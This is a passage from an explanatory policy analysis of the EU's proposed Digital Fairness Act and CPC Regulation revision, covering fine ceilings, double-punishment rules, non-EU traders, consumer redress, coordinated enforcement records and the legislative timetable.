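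The rule matters because EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its rigged diesel engines, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the ban on double punishment also covers consumer-law fines like Italy's if the facts are the same. It allowed exceptions where clear rules provide for both proceedings and the authorities coordinate them closely. If Belgium had already fined Garnet €2 million, the company would argue that the Commission could no longer fine it for the same messages. A company might therefore welcome a small national fine.

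The choice also has a political side. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that the Commission has damaged its credibility as an enforcer of digital rules by giving way to American pressure. It also sees a risk that the Commission might penalise foreign companies unfairly to please domestic industry. Its argument concerns digital rules in general but also applies to the DFA, since many of the companies large enough for a Commission case are American or Chinese. National authorities could take up a case that the Commission had dropped for political reasons, if the new CPC Regulation lets them.

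### The size of a fine

Article 35(6) of the DFA would allow the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. For coordinated national cases, Article 35(3) and (4) would keep the present rule, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Each country must set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at €2 million or more if the turnover is unknown.

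Suppose Garnet has a turnover of €20 billion worldwide, including €5 billion in the EU. Authorities from 20 countries join the coordinated case, and Garnet's turnover in those 20 countries is €4 billion. All 20 have set their maximum fine at the lowest level the law allows.

| Route | Basis | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated case, turnover known | 4% of €4 billion | €160 million |
| Coordinated case, turnover unknown | €2 million in each of 20 countries | €40 million |
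| Commission case | 6% of €20 billion | €1.2 billion |

The Commission's maximum fine is seven and a half times that of the national authorities, mostly because it is based on worldwide sales. Raising the rate from 4% to 6% would by itself add only €80 million. A European competitor that earns all of its €4 billion in those 20 countries would face at most €240 million from the Commission, compared with €160 million from the national authorities. The new route would raise maximum fines most for global companies, including those that make only a small share of their sales in Europe.

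The second row shows a perverse incentive. If Garnet hid its turnover, its maximum fine would fall by €120 million. It probably couldn't hide it for long, because the authorities can demand accounts from the company and payment data from banks. But the €2 million figure should be a fallback only for small traders that keep poor records.

Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. Under the UCPD, authorities should consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, the company's gains, any earlier infringements, and fines in other countries for the same practice. The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, which has the same 6% ceiling, and said it based the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches.

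Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely it is. If false stock messages raise Garnet's EU sales by 2%, they bring in €100 million a year, or €20 million in profit at a margin of 20%. Over a two-year investigation, Garnet earns €40 million in profit from them, and it keeps all of that if the case ends in a promise to stop. Even a fine of €160 million is worth risking if its likelihood is only one in ten, because the expected cost is €16 million. At the same odds, the expected cost of a €1.2 billion Commission fine would exceed the profit, but that of a €100 million fine would not. A higher maximum will therefore make little difference unless the Commission opens enough cases and is willing to impose large fines.

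### Companies outside the EU

Garnet has no office in the EU, so the Belgian authority might struggle to serve its letters. According to EUbusiness, the revised CPC Regulation would make companies based elsewhere name a legal representative inside the EU, who would have to cooperate with national authorities and the Commission.

The representative's usefulness depends on whether authorities can hold them liable. The DSA also requires foreign platforms to appoint a representative, and it lets authorities hold the representative liable for breaches. Without such liability, Garnet could hire an office service in Dublin that forwards letters to Singapore and owns nothing worth seizing. A liable representative would insist on guarantees or a say in how the company behaves, and would charge more for the risk. Those terms are reasonable for a company with €5 billion in European sales, but not for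 a potter in Canada who sends three bowls a year to France, so the law needs an exemption for occasional sellers.

The duty also does little against a company that ignores it. Authorities could seize Garnet's stock or bank balances in Europe if it has any. EuroCommerce wants the EU to be able to temporarily limit or suspend a company's access to the market. This would be much more effective than writing to a company in Singapore, but it would punish the honest sellers on a marketplace along with its operator. Such a measure would need at least the safeguards that apply when an authority blocks a website.

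### What consumers could claim in court

Fines go into public budgets, so the woman in Ghent receives none of the money. She can sue under national law for compensation and the other remedies in the UCPD, and the DFA should preserve those remedies.

The blacklist would help a buyer less than it would help the authority, because she still has to show a loss to get compensation. If she paid €60 for a coat worth €60 and likes it, her loss is probably zero, however false the message was. An airline passenger who paid €14 for pre-ticked insurance has a much easier claim because the receipt shows the loss.

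Hardly anyone goes to court over €14, so the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers, either to stop a practice or to get money back. For 100,000 passengers, the €14 insurance charges would add up to €1.4 million. Some countries include all affected residents unless they opt out, while others require each person to sign up, which people rarely do for small sums. The directive covers breaches of the UCPD, and organisations could bring such actions under the DFA too.

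An authority's final decision that a company broke the law can serve as evidence in these actions. Commitments are less useful, because a company usually makes them without admitting anything. An organisation that sued Garnet after a settlement would have to prove for itself that the stock figures were false, and might never see the stock records that the authorities collected.

European Consumer Centre Spain (2026) reports that ECC-Net, the network of consumer advisers to which it belongs, asked for enforcement actions to lead more directly to refunds and compensation. The Commission's highlights of the revision do not mention such a link. Parliament and the Council could create one by requiring authorities to consider refunds before they accept any commitment.

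### The record of coordinated cases

Several well-known coordinated cases ended in commitments rather than fines.

| Company | Main subject | Time until commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cancelling Prime | Little more than a year after the complaint |
| TikTok | Hidden advertising and children | 16 months after the complaint |
| WhatsApp | Unclear changes to its terms | 20 months after the complaint |
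| Temu | False urgency and other practices | About two years after the authorities' notice |
| 21 airlines | Misleading climate claims | 29 months after the complaint |

These are prominent examples and not a representative sample, so they can't establish how often coordinated cases end this way. National authorities sometimes fine a company separately while the coordinated case is running, as France did with Shein.

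Commitments can change a website in every EU country at once, as Amazon's did, and the authorities do not have to defend a decision in court for years. But a company can profit from a practice until the authorities object, then stop at no further cost, and other companies learn that they can do the same.

People who work with the system are somewhat divided about it. ECC-Net's *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026) reports a survey of its own centres, whose main concerns were speed and perceived outcomes. A month later, BEUC and ECC-Net's joint statement, *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement* (2026), credited EU-wide alerts with positive outcomes. Both can be right if the alerts work but take too long. EuroCommerce notes that the Commission's own 2024 report on the regulation identified several shortcomings.

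Business and consumer groups both argue in BEUC's *Joint statement on CPC revision* (2025) that faster procedures would shorten the time in which dishonest traders wrongly profit. For Garnet, each month saved would be worth about €1.7 million in profit.

The Commission would not necessarily be faster. It took two years to fine X after opening formal proceedings, about as long as the authorities took to get commitments from Temu. A false stock message should be easier to prove than most breaches of the DSA, but a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros will contest every step. The main gain would be a single decision backed by a credible fine, which could also make companies offer better commitments earlier.

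### The retailers' objection

On 12 November 2026, the day after the proposal, EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe called for better enforcement without new burdens for businesses that already comply. They support a stronger role for the Commission in EU-wide cases if its powers are clearly defined and proportionate. But they expect the DFA to add "disproportionate compliance costs" for trustworthy retailers while non-EU competitors keep ignoring the rules. They also cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate to deal with dark patterns.

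This objection is partly convincing. The Commission needs a regulation to act against Garnet, but that regulation would not need to contain new bans. The legislature could copy the UCPD into a regulation word for word, and the Commission could then pursue false deadlines under the 2005 blacklist. The need for central enforcement therefore does not justify the rest of the DFA, which needs a separate justification.

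The cost argument depends on the rule. An honest shop would pay almost nothing to comply with a ban on invented stock figures, but more to review every accurate message about availability, add a termination button and prepare renewal notices. The retailers also object to the proposed limits on price comparisons and regret that the DFA leaves the existing rules on announcing discounts unchanged, though neither complaint has much to do with the blacklist.

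The Commission says stronger enforcement would protect honest businesses from unfair competition, and Commissioner McGrath promises "simpler rules" and "stricter enforcement", as The Brussels Times reports. One law instead of 27 national ones would be simpler for a retailer that sells across borders, but a shop that sells only in Portugal would gain nothing from this and would still have to learn the new rules.

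Sibony and other academic lawyers think a regulation may make cross-border enforcement stronger, "particularly if accompanied by" the CPC reform. The reform matters because Article 30(4) of the DFA refers to a chapter that exists only in the separate CPC proposal. If that proposal stalled, the Commission would have a power without a procedure for using it. Presenting both proposals as one package reduces this risk, but Parliament and the Council can still negotiate them at different speeds.

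An earlier delay gives some reason for caution about the timetable. In *The Age of Consumer Law Enforcement in the European Union*, Biard, a BEUC lawyer and academic, expected a package with a revised CPC Regulation by the end of 2023. The Commission presented other parts of that package in October 2023, but the CPC revision came three years later.

### The steps to adoption

A parliamentary committee normally amends the proposal before the full Parliament settles its negotiating position. In the Council, a position needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The two institutions then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help and vote on it.

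Neither institution had taken a position on the DFA by 12 November, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and such positions usually take months. Earlier statements give some indication of what to expect. Parliament called for legislation in its 2023 resolution on addictive design, and again in May and November 2025. Its consumer protection committee scheduled a hearing on the CPC revision for 25 February 2026, with a EuroCommerce director among the speakers, according to EuroCommerce's *Public hearing on the revision of the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation*.

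A day after that hearing, ministers approved conclusions on consumer policy, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 call on Commission to strengthen consumer protection against misleading online practices* (2026). The conclusions recognise "the need to address existing regulatory gaps". The word "possible" appears before "existing" in a Council of the EU working paper from the same month, but not in the approved text. Governments have therefore accepted that there are gaps, but have not committed to a particular way of filling them or to fines of 6%.

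Under Article 40, the DFA would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short for a law requiring businesses across the consumer internet to redesign their interfaces. The DSA gave most platforms 15 months, and the GDPR gave companies two years. Removing a false stock message takes an afternoon, but a subscription service may have to rebuild its sign-up, renewal and cancellation pages together.

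A year before the proposal, Goodwin thought the DFA could enter into force by late 2027, which would mean it applies from late 2028. The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the DFA would enter into force in October 2028 and apply from October 2029, after the European elections due that June.

The new CPC Regulation could take even longer. The Commission proposed the present version in May 2016, the EU adopted it in December 2017, and it did not apply until January 2020. If the new version also gives authorities two years to prepare, the blacklist could bind Garnet for a year or more before the Commission has the power to fine it.
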